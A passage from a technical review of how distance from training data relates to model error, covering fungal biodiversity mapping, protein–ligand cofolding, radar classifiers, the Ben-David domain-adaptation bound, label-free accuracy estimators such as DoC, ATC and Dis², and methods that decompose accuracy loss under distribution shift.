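Density and distance both matter in a large set of field data. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (Young, Van Nuland and colleagues, 2026) predicted the number of fungal species living on tree roots at about 12,000 places in Europe and Asia, using features from a neural network trained to summarize a year of satellite images. The best model explained 55% of the variation.

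The tenth of samples with the largest errors accounted for 39.7% of the total error. These samples had an average of 8 other samples within a kilometre, compared with 87 for the rest. They were also 0.83 standard deviations farther from the training data in the feature space. Absolute errors tend to be larger where there are more species, but both differences remained when the researchers measured error relative to the number of species.

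A difference of 0.83 standard deviations is large by the usual conventions, but distance still does not identify individual bad predictions very well. If distances in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, a random sample from the worst tenth would be farther from its nearest training examples than a random other sample 72% of the time, and flagging the most distant tenth of all samples would catch only about 28% of the worst ones.

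Young and colleagues ran a similar test with density. The 10% of samples with the fewest neighbours accounted for about 17% of the total error, 1.67 times their expected share. This is useful for deciding where to take more samples, but most of the error is in the other 90%.

The cause is also uncertain, because many of the worst predictions were in the Siberian Arctic and in seasonal wetlands, which have extreme conditions as well as few samples. Taking more samples there would show how much of the error comes from the lack of data.

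### Chemistry and the shape of molecules

Chemists call the range of molecules for which a model is reliable its *applicability domain*. Models that predict how a drug molecule, or *ligand*, fits into a protein provide an unusually good test of whether distance from the training data affects error. The best known of these, AlphaFold3, predicts the positions of all the atoms from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula.

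Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold3 and three similar models on 2,600 protein–ligand structures published after the models' training data ended in September 2021. For each structure, they searched the training data for the most similar one. They measured similarity by multiplying two scores: how much of the protein's binding pocket the two structures share, and how well the ligands overlap in position, shape and chemical features. If the structures share 90% of the pocket and their ligands overlap by 60%, the similarity is 54 out of 100.

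A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's atoms were within 2 ångströms of their true positions on average (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and its contacts with the protein were accurate. All four models succeeded less often as similarity to the training data fell. The trend remained when the researchers kept only one structure from each group of similar ones, so a few heavily studied proteins did not cause it.

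Unfamiliar structures might also be intrinsically harder to predict. Škrinjar and colleagues tested this by using an older, physics-based program to fit each ligand into the true shape of its protein. The program's success rate was about the same at every level of similarity to the training data, so the unfamiliar ligands were not physically harder to place. This is a better control for difficulty than most studies of distance have. But the program started from the correct pocket, so the test cannot rule out that the pockets themselves were harder to predict. When the program used the pockets that AlphaFold3 predicted, its success rate also fell as similarity fell.

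More training data brought test structures closer to the training set but did not make the models better at a given distance. A newer model, Boltz-2, trained on more than 25,000 additional entries from the public database of protein structures. The extra data left fewer test structures in the unfamiliar range, but Boltz-2 was no more successful than its predecessor on those that remained. On familiar structures, copying the ligand's position from the most similar training structure did almost as well as AlphaFold3, although this result depends on being able to pick the best training structure and the best of 25 attempts.

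The choice of distance measure also affects which test cases count as new. Developers often count a test protein as new if its sequence matches less than 40% of any training protein's, but some proteins below that limit have nearly the same pocket as a training protein and hold their ligand in the same way. Conversely, among test structures with a similarity of only 30 to 40, the protein matched more than 60% of its training counterpart's sequence on average, and the pocket matched more than 80%. The ligand's position in these structures was new, and the models often got it wrong.

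Splitting by date does not guarantee that test data are far from the training data either. Every structure in the new test set was newer than the training data, but three quarters of the ligands still had a similarity above 50. In PoseBusters, an older and widely used test set, 87% of the structures had a similarity above 50.

Density again explained some of the exceptions. The models did fairly well on some ligands whose closest training structure was not very similar, but most of these were common molecules with more than 100 closely related molecules elsewhere in the training data. Without these common molecules, success fell more steadily as similarity decreased.

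*Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* also compares these models on familiar and unfamiliar molecules, in this case peptides (short chains of amino acids). Boltz-2 was the most accurate of three models on a test set that overlapped with its training data. After the researchers removed the overlapping structures, all three did much worse, and Boltz-2 was slightly less accurate than the other two.

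*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports more favourable results for three models, which predicted how hundreds of ligands bind to one enzyme, Mac1, and often succeeded with ligands unlike those in their training data. Between 90% and 92% of the predicted ligands had their centre within 2.5 ångströms of the correct position, compared with 80% for a physics-based program. This standard is looser than Škrinjar and colleagues' because a ligand can be in the right place but point the wrong way. The two results may also be compatible, because a ligand with an unfamiliar chemical formula can still sit in the pocket like a familiar one, so it would be distant from the training data by formula but not by position.

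### Radar images

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) presents what looks like a clear counterexample. The researchers trained 50 neural networks to recognize ten types of target in radar images. The training images were computer simulations with strong random noise added so that the networks would also work on real images.

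Distances between images were measured in the last internal layer of each network. An image counted as outlying if it was farther from its nearest training image than 99% of the training images were from their own nearest training images. The table shows the range of results for the four networks examined in detail.

| Test images | Share outlying | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, not outlying | Accuracy, outlying |
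|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% | 94–96% | 69–83% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% | 83–100% | 92–98% |
| Real, similar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% | 76–92% | 52–78% |
| Real, steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% | 36–100% | 25–80% |

The networks classified the simulated images without noise more accurately than the real images from a similar angle, even though the simulated images had far more outliers. Rainey and colleagues conclude that detecting outliers cannot replace measuring accuracy.

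That is right for comparisons between these sets of images, but distance was informative within the set of real images from a similar angle. All four networks did worse on the outlying images there, by 10 to 24 percentage points. The same was true of the simulated images with noise. The last row is weak evidence on this, because it includes at most 21 non-outlying images for each network.

Also, 806 of the 1,345 images without noise were the originals of the training images, before the researchers added noise. They were far from the training data because they lacked that noise, and removing noise probably makes a target easier to recognize. The distance measure therefore reflected a difference that hardly matters for the task.

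This problem differs from the one with protein sequences, where the distance missed a change that mattered. The remedy for both is to give more weight to the features that affect the answer. The importance weights in the DI do this to some extent, but they come from the trained model. If the model has learned to recognize wolves by the snow, snow will get a high weight.

A test category can also be new without being far from the training data. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 625,000 artificial data sets from 16 families of probability distributions to estimate how strongly two variables depend on each other. It was more accurate than older methods even on families absent from its training data. The researchers still provide a check for data sets very far from the training data, where accuracy may fall.

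### Noisy labels

Even a well-chosen distance can explain only the part of the error that comes from a lack of similar examples. *Explicit applicability domain calculations*, a 2025 study of chemical models, separates three sources of uncertainty: noise in the training labels, limits of the model such as too little data, and molecules from a different distribution than the training data.

Label noise can hide the effect of distance almost completely. Suppose a model's predictions of species numbers are off by 5 species near the training data and by 15 far from it, but repeated surveys of the same plot differ by 30. These errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the measured error rises only from 30.4 to 33.5. If repeated surveys differed by only 3 species, it would rise from 5.8 to 15.3. The model is three times worse far from the training data in both cases, but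 a plot of error against distance would show this clearly only in the second.

Missing predictors have the same effect. If the number of species depends on past logging and nobody recorded the logging, two plots with the same climate can have very different counts, and the model will make large errors even where it has many similar examples. The simulations by Meyer and Pebesma and by Schumacher and colleagues had almost no such error, because the researchers computed the true values directly from the climate data. Both groups warn that the relationship between distance and error will be weaker for variables that are harder to predict.

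Noise can also vary across the input space. If the densest part of the training data is the noisiest, error can fall with distance. A tester can sometimes detect this by taking some samples near the training data and some far from it, measuring each sample twice, and comparing how much the repeated measurements differ in the two groups.

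## Can the distance between two data sets predict a drop in accuracy?

The distance between two data sets can show that conditions have changed, but it predicts the drop in accuracy well only when the new shift resembles shifts whose effect on accuracy the tester has already measured. Estimates that use the model's own outputs usually predict the drop better, although they also fail on some natural shifts.

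A hospital that wants to buy an X-ray classifier may have thousands of its own X-rays but no labels for them. If the distance between its X-rays and the training data predicted the classifier's accuracy, the hospital could skip the labelling.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in new conditions. They call the training distribution the *source* and the new one the *target*. For problems with two classes, every classifier h in a class H satisfies

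ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½ d<sub>HΔH</sub>(S, T) + λ

H contains every classifier that the training method could have produced, such as all linear classifiers, and ε<sub>T</sub>(h) is the error on the target. The terms on the right are:

- ε<sub>S</sub>(h), the classifier's error on the source, which a tester measures with ordinary labelled data.
- d<sub>HΔH</sub>, the *HΔH-divergence*. Take any two classifiers in H and find the inputs on which they disagree. Half the divergence is the largest possible gap between the share of source inputs and the share of target inputs in such a region. If some pair disagrees on 5% of the source and 45% of the target, half the divergence is at least 0.40.
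- λ, the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can reach. It is small if one rule works well in both places.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*:

1. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which they disagree.
2. That share exceeds the corresponding share of source inputs by at most half the divergence.
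3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ε<sub>S</sub>(h*) of the inputs.

Adding these up gives the bound, and λ is the sum of the two errors of h*.

### Four ways to measure the distance

Nobody can check every pair of classifiers, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate the divergence. They mix unlabelled source and target samples and train a *domain classifier* to tell which set each sample came from. The estimated divergence is 2 × (1 − 2 × error), where error is the domain classifier's error rate. It runs from 0, when the classifier cannot tell the sets apart and its error is 50%, to 2, when it separates them perfectly.

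A toy example shows how this compares with other common distances. Suppose images have one feature, brightness, with three levels.

| | Dark (0) | Dim (1) | Bright (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| New images | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The best domain classifier assigns bright images to the training set and the rest to the new set. It correctly classifies 70% of the training images and 80% of the new ones, so its accuracy is 75% and the divergence is 1.0.

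The *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of the data moved times how far it moves. Here, 40% of the images must move two levels, from bright to dark, and 10% must move one level, from bright to dim. The Wasserstein distance is 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.9.

The *Fréchet distance* treats each set as a bell curve and compares their averages and standard deviations. The average brightness is 1.6 in the training images and 0.7 in the new ones, and the standard deviations are 0.66 and 0.78. The squared distance is 0.9² + 0.12² = 0.82.

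*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is computed from a measure of similarity between two images. A common choice gives 1 for images of equal brightness, 0.61 for images one level apart and 0.14 for those two levels apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two training images, plus the average similarity between two new images, minus twice the average similarity between a training image and a new one. Here it is 0.75 + 0.66 − 2 × 0.53 = 0.35. It would be 0 if the two distributions were identical.

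These calculations involve neither labels nor the model whose accuracy is in question. Suppose two vehicle detectors have the following accuracies:

| | Dark | Dim | Bright | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 96% | 98% | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| Detector B | 50% | 90% | 98% | 91.6% | 71.6% |

Under the same shift, A's accuracy falls by 1.4 points and B's by 20. A distance computed from the images alone could not have predicted both drops. Researchers usually measure distance in the model's internal features, so the result depends partly on the model, but the measurement still doesn't use the new labels.

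### Why the bound is not a forecast

In the toy example, half the divergence is 0.5 or more if H includes simple brightness rules. The bound on A's error is therefore at least 52.7%, although A's actual error is 4.1%. For B, the bound is at least 58.4%, and the actual error is 28.4%. Both bounds are correct but too loose to help a buyer, because the divergence comes from the worst pair of classifiers in H, and the model and the best joint classifier are rarely that pair.

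The last term, λ, also depends on the target labels. Suppose the bank's mix of applicants stays the same after the recession, but 30% of them now do the opposite of what they would have done before. The divergence is zero, yet a model that used to be perfect is now wrong 30% of the time. The loss comes entirely from λ, which the bank cannot calculate from the applications. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a classifier from the source.

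The domain classifier also gives only a lower limit on the divergence, because a better classifier might separate the sets more accurately, but an upper bound on the error requires an upper limit on the divergence.

Estimating the divergence from a finite sample also adds a term to the bound:

4 √((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in H are. The number of unlabelled samples from each set is m, and the confidence level is 1 − δ. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers with d = 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each set and 95% confidence, the extra term is 9.7, while the highest possible error rate is 1. Lowering the term to 0.05 would take about 400 million reviews from each set.

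The researchers used the bound to compare sources and didn't intend it as a numerical estimate for these data. They trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones and tested them on clothing reviews. Classifiers trained on reviews more distant from these made more errors. This supports using distance to choose between possible training sets for one task, although the researchers tried only a handful of product types.

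### Eight tasks with the same shift

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) shows that detecting a shift can reveal little about how much it harms a model's performance. The study used supply-chain data to train models for eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms. The training data ended in February 2020, just before the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted trade, and the test data began after July 2020.

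Lee measured the loss of *conformal coverage*, which is how often a model's set of possible labels contains the true one. The target was 90%, but conformal prediction guarantees this only if the new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data. The table compares coverage on held-out data from February to July 2020 with coverage on the later data, averaged over 50 training runs.

| Task | Possible labels | Coverage, February to July | Coverage, later | Drop in points |
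|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Shipping point (per item) | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Delivery terms (per item) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
| Plant (per item) | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms (per order) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

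Three standard measures detected a shift in all eight tasks: MMD, a domain classifier and the *population stability index*, which lenders use to compare how often each range of values occurs in two periods. None had a rank correlation above 0.19 with the drop in coverage.

That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because with only eight tasks the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Lee also used a lenient threshold for detection with the stability index, counting any value above 0.002, while the conventional threshold is 0.1. The range of losses is more convincing. The five tasks without "per item" in the table have the same number of records and apparently use the same orders, so the distance between their inputs before and after the shift should be nearly the same. Yet their losses ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points.

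The domain classifier was also more than 99.9% accurate on every task, so its scores were too close together to rank the shifts by size. Order numbers may explain this. Only about 2% of them occurred in both the training and test periods, so a classifier could recognize new orders by their numbers alone.

Lee found a better predictor, the share of the model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important feature. This share had a rank correlation with the drop in coverage of 0.83 for the eight tasks and 0.85 for 16 tasks from nine fields. The top feature had 54% of the importance for payment terms, compared with 24% for delivery terms per order. The result for the eight tasks is tentative because Lee tried five measures of concentration and only this one was significant, and the number of possible labels alone had a correlation of 0.74. Across the 16 tasks, the relationship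 remained after controlling for the number of labels. The measure worked for gradient-boosted decision trees but was much weaker for neural networks. It also predicts lost coverage, which can differ from lost accuracy because a set of predicted labels can contain the correct one even when the model's first choice is wrong.

### Using the model's confidence

A classifier usually gives a probability for each class, and the highest of these is its *confidence*. If the probabilities were right on average, the average confidence on a set of images would equal the accuracy, so we could estimate accuracy without labels. But neural networks are often overconfident, and more so after a shift.

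*Difference of confidences* (DoC) partly corrects for this by using only the change in average confidence. Suppose a model has 88% accuracy and 92% average confidence on ordinary test images, and its average confidence falls to 80% on new images. Average confidence predicts an accuracy of 80%, while DoC subtracts the 12-point fall from 88% and predicts 76%.

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) compared DoC with distances between data sets. They used 12 kinds of neural network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For most methods, including their main version of DoC, they fitted a regression that predicts the loss of accuracy from the measured difference. They fitted it on images with artificial corruptions, such as blur, then tested it on other corruptions and on natural shifts, such as newly collected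 photographs, video frames and sketches.

On the other corruptions, Fréchet distance and DoC did equally well. Their predictions were off by 3.9 points on average, compared with 33 points when assuming no drop in accuracy. Distance therefore predicted the drop well when the regression had been fitted to similar shifts.

On the natural shifts, DoC was off by 5.0 points, average confidence by 9.2 and MMD by about 10. Fréchet distance did worse than average confidence, and the domain classifier was hardly better than assuming no drop in accuracy, which was off by 23 points. Distance may predict poorly because blur and a change of drawing style can move images equally far in the feature space but reduce accuracy by different amounts.

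DoC failed on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a model had misclassified them. Its predictions were off by 39 points, or 29 when Guillory and colleagues fitted the regression on natural shifts. The models often misclassified these photographs with high confidence.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) introduces *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which uses a cutoff instead of the average. If a model gets 880 of 1,000 ordinary test images right, the tester picks the cutoff that the model's confidence exceeds on exactly 880 of the 1,000 images, say 0.70. If its confidence exceeds 0.70 on 740 of 1,000 new images, the predicted accuracy is 74%.

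The method can predict accuracy correctly even if the model misclassifies some images above the cutoff. On the ordinary images, the model might get 40 above the cutoff wrong and 40 below it right, so the two kinds of mistake cancel. The prediction fails when they no longer cancel. If the model gets 90 of the 740 new images above the cutoff wrong and 50 of those below it right, the true accuracy is 70%, not the predicted 74%. Checking whether the mistakes still cancel requires labels.

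Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy when a model gives the same answer to everything. If a classifier calls every image a dog with 99% confidence and the images show ten kinds of animal in equal numbers, it is right only 10% of the time. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) therefore combine confidence with how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*. They found that the combination generally worked better than either alone. Their best measure, the *nuclear norm*, is a single number computed from the table of all predicted probabilities. It is high when a model is confident about individual images and also uses many classes. They acknowledge that such measures can fail when some classes are much more common than others.

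### Disagreement bounds

DoC and ATC each give a single estimate with no margin of safety. Rosenfeld and Garg introduced *disagreement discrepancy* (Dis²) in 2023 to obtain a usefully tight upper limit on the error. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) describes the method and proposes a refinement.

Dis² replaces the worst pair of classifiers in the Ben-David bound with a pair that includes the actual model. The tester trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the model on source images and disagree with it as often as possible on target images. The upper bound on the model's target error is its source error, plus the critic's disagreement with it on the target, minus their disagreement on the source, plus a term for sampling error.

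Suppose the model's source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source images and 25% of target images. The limit on target error is 10 + 25 − 3 = 32%, plus about 5 points for sampling error with 5,000 images from each set and a 99% confidence level. If a critic trained to disagree on target images can't do so without also disagreeing on source images, there is less room for the true target labels to differ from the model's predictions.

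The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The same labelling rule must hold for both source and target, so λ is zero and conditional shift is excluded. The critic's predictions must also differ from the model's at least as much as the true labels do. The second assumption seems reasonable because the true labels aren't chosen to make a particular model fail, but checking either assumption requires target labels.

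Where source and target images look alike, the critic has to agree with the model on the source images and disagree with it on nearly identical target images. Mishra and Liu argue that this makes the error estimate too pessimistic. Their refinement, *overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy* (ODD), uses a domain classifier to estimate how likely each target image is to come from the target. It gives less weight to disagreement on images that could equally well have come from the source.

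They compared the methods on 11 collections of data, mostly images. The table gives their results for models they trained without adjusting the internal features to make source and target look alike. A prediction is safe if it doesn't overstate the model's accuracy.

| Method | Average error in points | Safe predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 16% |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% |
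| Dis², critic uses the model's outputs | 15.3 | 99% |
| ODD, critic uses the model's outputs | 11.9 | 93% |
| Dis², critic uses internal features | 28.4 | 100% |
| ODD, critic uses internal features | 25.4 | 99% |

ATC came closest on average but overstated accuracy in most cases. A tester deciding whether a model is safe to use may prefer Dis², even though it would reject some good models. ODD is tighter, but the version that uses outputs failed in 7% of cases at a nominal 99% confidence level, so its assumptions don't always hold. Mishra and Liu suspect it sometimes overestimates how much the two sets overlap.

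Dis² and ODD were less safe for models trained with *domain-adversarial* methods, which push a network to produce internal features that look the same for source and target. With a critic that used the outputs, Dis² was safe in 75% of cases and ODD in 73%. Such training can make two sets look close by discarding information that the model needs. When it does, a small distance is weak evidence that the model works on the target.

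### ODP-Bench

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these methods. It covers 1,444 trained models, 29 test sets and 10 methods for predicting accuracy without labels. For each test set, the researchers ranked the available models with each method and measured the rank correlation with the models' true accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the method ordered the models exactly right, and −1 means it reversed the order. The researchers call a method effective on a test set if the correlation is above 0.7.

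The table shows 12 of the test sets. It includes ATC, DoC, *agreement*, which is based on how often different models give the same answer, and COTT, which measures a Wasserstein distance between a model's predicted labels on the new data and the true labels of the validation data.

| Test set | Shift | ATC | DoC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
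| CIFAR-100-C | Corruption | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 2 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New collection | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| DomainNet | Style | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 2 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
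| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA | Demographics | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Demographics | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. The overall counts support this, since methods were effective in 60% of their pairings with the four corrupted test sets and 32% of their pairings with the 25 others. However, only two methods worked on TinyImageNet-C, which is synthetic, while nine worked on NICO++, which has natural changes of background. The researchers suggest that NICO++ is easy because its shift is mostly covariate, meaning that the relation between image and label hardly changes.

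The conclusion is also too negative about the best methods, since ATC and agreement were each effective on 16 of the 25 natural test sets. But a tester will find it hard to know beforehand whether a new shift is more like ImageNet-V2, where both were almost perfect, or like Camelyon17, where ranking tissue-slide classifiers by agreement would have favoured the worse ones.

The failures on the last three test sets in the table seem to have two causes. In CelebA, most blond people in the training data are women, but the test set contains only blond men. Models learn the association and classify these men as not blond with high confidence, so methods that rely on confidence can't detect the errors. To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues tried five methods on single categories of a data set without such strong associations. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

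COTT's strongly negative values probably have another cause, which is that each of these three test sets contains only one true label. Every bird in the Waterbirds test set is a waterbird, for example, and every patient in the CheXpert test set is ill. The better a model is, the more often it predicts that one label, and the further its predictions depart from the mix of labels in the validation data. A method that treats this departure as a sign of error will rank the best models last. Anyone who tests a model on a narrow set of cases, such as rainy nights or patients with one disease, could run into the same problem.

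Some methods also did worse on the benchmark than in earlier studies. DoC was effective on only five of the 29 test sets, and the nuclear norm on seven. This may be partly because ranking different models on one test set is a different task from predicting one model's accuracy on many test sets. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and another's from 80% to 65%. The first has the larger drop but is still more accurate, so ranking the models by drop alone would put them in the wrong order. Conversely, a method that overstated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a perfect rank correlation.

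The ten methods don't include the simplest alternative, ranking the models by their accuracy on ordinary test data. For many groups of models, that accuracy is closely correlated with accuracy after a shift, so a high correlation in the table doesn't prove that a method got useful information from the new images.

### What a small labelled sample adds

No method can determine accuracy from unlabelled data without an assumption about the labels. The same 1,000 images and predictions are compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%, depending on the true labels. ATC works only if its confidence cutoff still holds on the test data, and Dis² works only if a single labelling rule applies to both data sets. If the assumption fails, adding unlabelled images makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it.

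A few labels can replace these assumptions. If accuracy is estimated from n randomly chosen labelled images, the average error is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. For a model that is right half the time, 64 images give an average error of 5 points, the same as DoC's on natural shifts in the study by Guillory and colleagues. For a model that is right 80% of the time, 41 images are enough. The estimate also remains valid under a conditional shift, and its uncertainty can be calculated. If the model is right on 80 of 100 images, the Wilson confidence interval is 71% to 87%, and if it is right on 320 of 400, the interval is 76% to 84%.

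The sample has to be drawn at random from the conditions in which the model will work. It also gives little information about rare combinations. If 2% of the images show rainy nights, a sample of 64 will contain one or two of them. Unlabelled data remain useful when labels are very expensive or when conditions change too quickly for anyone to keep labelling. They can also be used to detect when a new sample should be labelled.

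Labelled target samples can also improve the model. Ben-David and colleagues analyze training that minimizes a weighted average of the errors on source and target data, and derive the weights that make their bound lowest. The target data should count for more when the sets are further apart or when there are more target labels. For values close to those of their Amazon reviews, the formula gives a cutoff of about 3,130 labelled target reviews, above which training should ignore the source data, however much there is. Below the cutoff, a mixture is usually best. Their experiments showed the same general pattern. A tester who uses target labels for training needs a separate set of them to measure the result.

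## Why do shifts of equal size cost different amounts of accuracy?

Shifts of equal size can reduce accuracy by different amounts for two reasons. The conditions that become more common may be easy or hard for the model, and the relationship between inputs and labels may change even when the inputs look the same. A tester with labelled data from before and after the shift can estimate how much each contributes to the drop in accuracy.

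### Change of mix and change within cells

Suppose a tester sorts the data into cells that don't overlap, such as day and night. Each cell has a share p of the source data and a share q of the target data, and the model has an accuracy in that cell on each. Overall accuracy is the average of the cell accuracies, weighted by the shares, so it changes by

Σ q × a<sub>target</sub> − Σ p × a<sub>source</sub>

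Subtracting and adding Σ q × a<sub>source</sub> splits this into two parts:

change = Σ (q − p) × a<sub>source</sub> + Σ q × (a<sub>target</sub> − a<sub>source</sub>)

The first sum is the *change of mix*, the effect of some conditions becoming more common while the model's accuracy in each stays the same. The second is the *within-cell change*, the effect of the model becoming more or less accurate under the same recorded conditions.

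| | Source share | Target share | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Night | 10% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 77.5% |

Accuracy falls by 15 points here. The change of mix accounts for 10 of those points (−0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = −0.10), and the within-cell change accounts for the other 5 (0.5 × (0.60 − 0.70) = −0.05).

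With two cells, the effect of the change of mix on accuracy equals the share of the data that moved times the gap in accuracy between the cells, here 40% times 25 points, or 10 points. If the model had been 93% accurate at night, the same shift would have lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. A distance between the inputs doesn't reflect the gap in accuracy, as the earlier example of two vehicle detectors showed.

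The split between the change of mix and the within-cell change depends on which accuracies the tester uses to calculate the effect of the change of mix. With the target accuracies, the change of mix explains 14 points and the within-cell change only 1. Night images became both more common and harder, and the 4 points that come from the combination can be assigned to either part.

A change in accuracy within a cell, such as night images, doesn't prove a conditional shift. Suppose the model gets 80% of dry night images right and 40% of rainy ones. If rain makes up a quarter of the night images in the source and half in the target, accuracy at night falls from 70% to 60%. A tester who had recorded the weather would attribute this drop to the changed mix of dry and rainy images.

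The formula is undefined for a cell with no source test data, because a<sub>source</sub> then has no value. Suppose 20% of the target images show rainy nights, the model gets 40% of those right, and the source test set contains none. If the model would also have scored 40% on rainy nights in the source, the loss on them is a change of mix. If it would have scored 95%, most of the loss is a within-cell change. The tester can't find out which. Coverage gaps matter most in these cells, because training and test sets often come from the same pool, and a combination missing from the source test set is often missing from the training set too.

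A tester also can't add up the results for all t-way interactions, because they overlap. An image with 10 factors belongs to 45 two-way combinations of values, so adding them all up would count every error 45 times. The combinations for one chosen set of factors, such as time of day and weather, don't overlap, so the formula works for those. Another set of factors will usually split the same loss differently.

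### Splitting the loss without cells

Inputs such as income or pixel values are too varied to sort into a few cells. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, extend the split to such inputs with a method they call DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). They compare the source and target over a *shared distribution*, an artificial mix that favours inputs common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input x in the source and target, its density in the shared distribution is proportional to

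p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The tester doesn't need to know these densities. With equal numbers of source and target samples, the steps are:

1. Train a domain classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.
2. Weight each source sample by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target sample by the probability that it came from the source.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on the source, the weighted source, the weighted target and the target.

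The drop from each accuracy to the next has its own meaning:

- From source to weighted source, the model loses accuracy because familiar but harder inputs have become more common.
- From weighted source to weighted target, the inputs have the same distribution, so the loss comes from a conditional shift.
- From weighted target to target, the loss comes from inputs that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source.

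The four accuracies in the day and night example are 92.5%, 89.9%, 87.8% and 77.5%, so DISDE attributes about 2 of the 15 points lost to the within-cell change, while the earlier formula gave 5 or 1. Cai and colleagues report that other definitions of the shared distribution led to similar conclusions in practice. Still, a statement such as "a third of the loss came from conditional shift" means little unless we know how the analyst weighted the inputs.

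The table shows how many points each part lowered accuracy by in their experiments. The standard errors, estimated by resampling the data, are all below 1 point.

| Experiment | Harder familiar inputs | Conditional shift | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, people up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Employment, mostly people up to 25 to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
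| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, domain-adversarial training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first three experiments, models predict from census data whether someone has a job. For Maryland, the researchers deliberately created a conditional shift by leaving out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland than in West Virginia. DISDE correctly attributed most of the loss to conditional shift. When the researchers added education back and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

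The age experiments show that the remedy depends on the cause of the shift. A model trained only on people up to 25 needed data on older people, and training a new model with such data raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but had too many young ones, giving the older people more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Both models were tested on the general population, so it is odd that reweighting a skewed sample led to much higher accuracy than collecting new data. The size of these gains may therefore not carry over to other cases.

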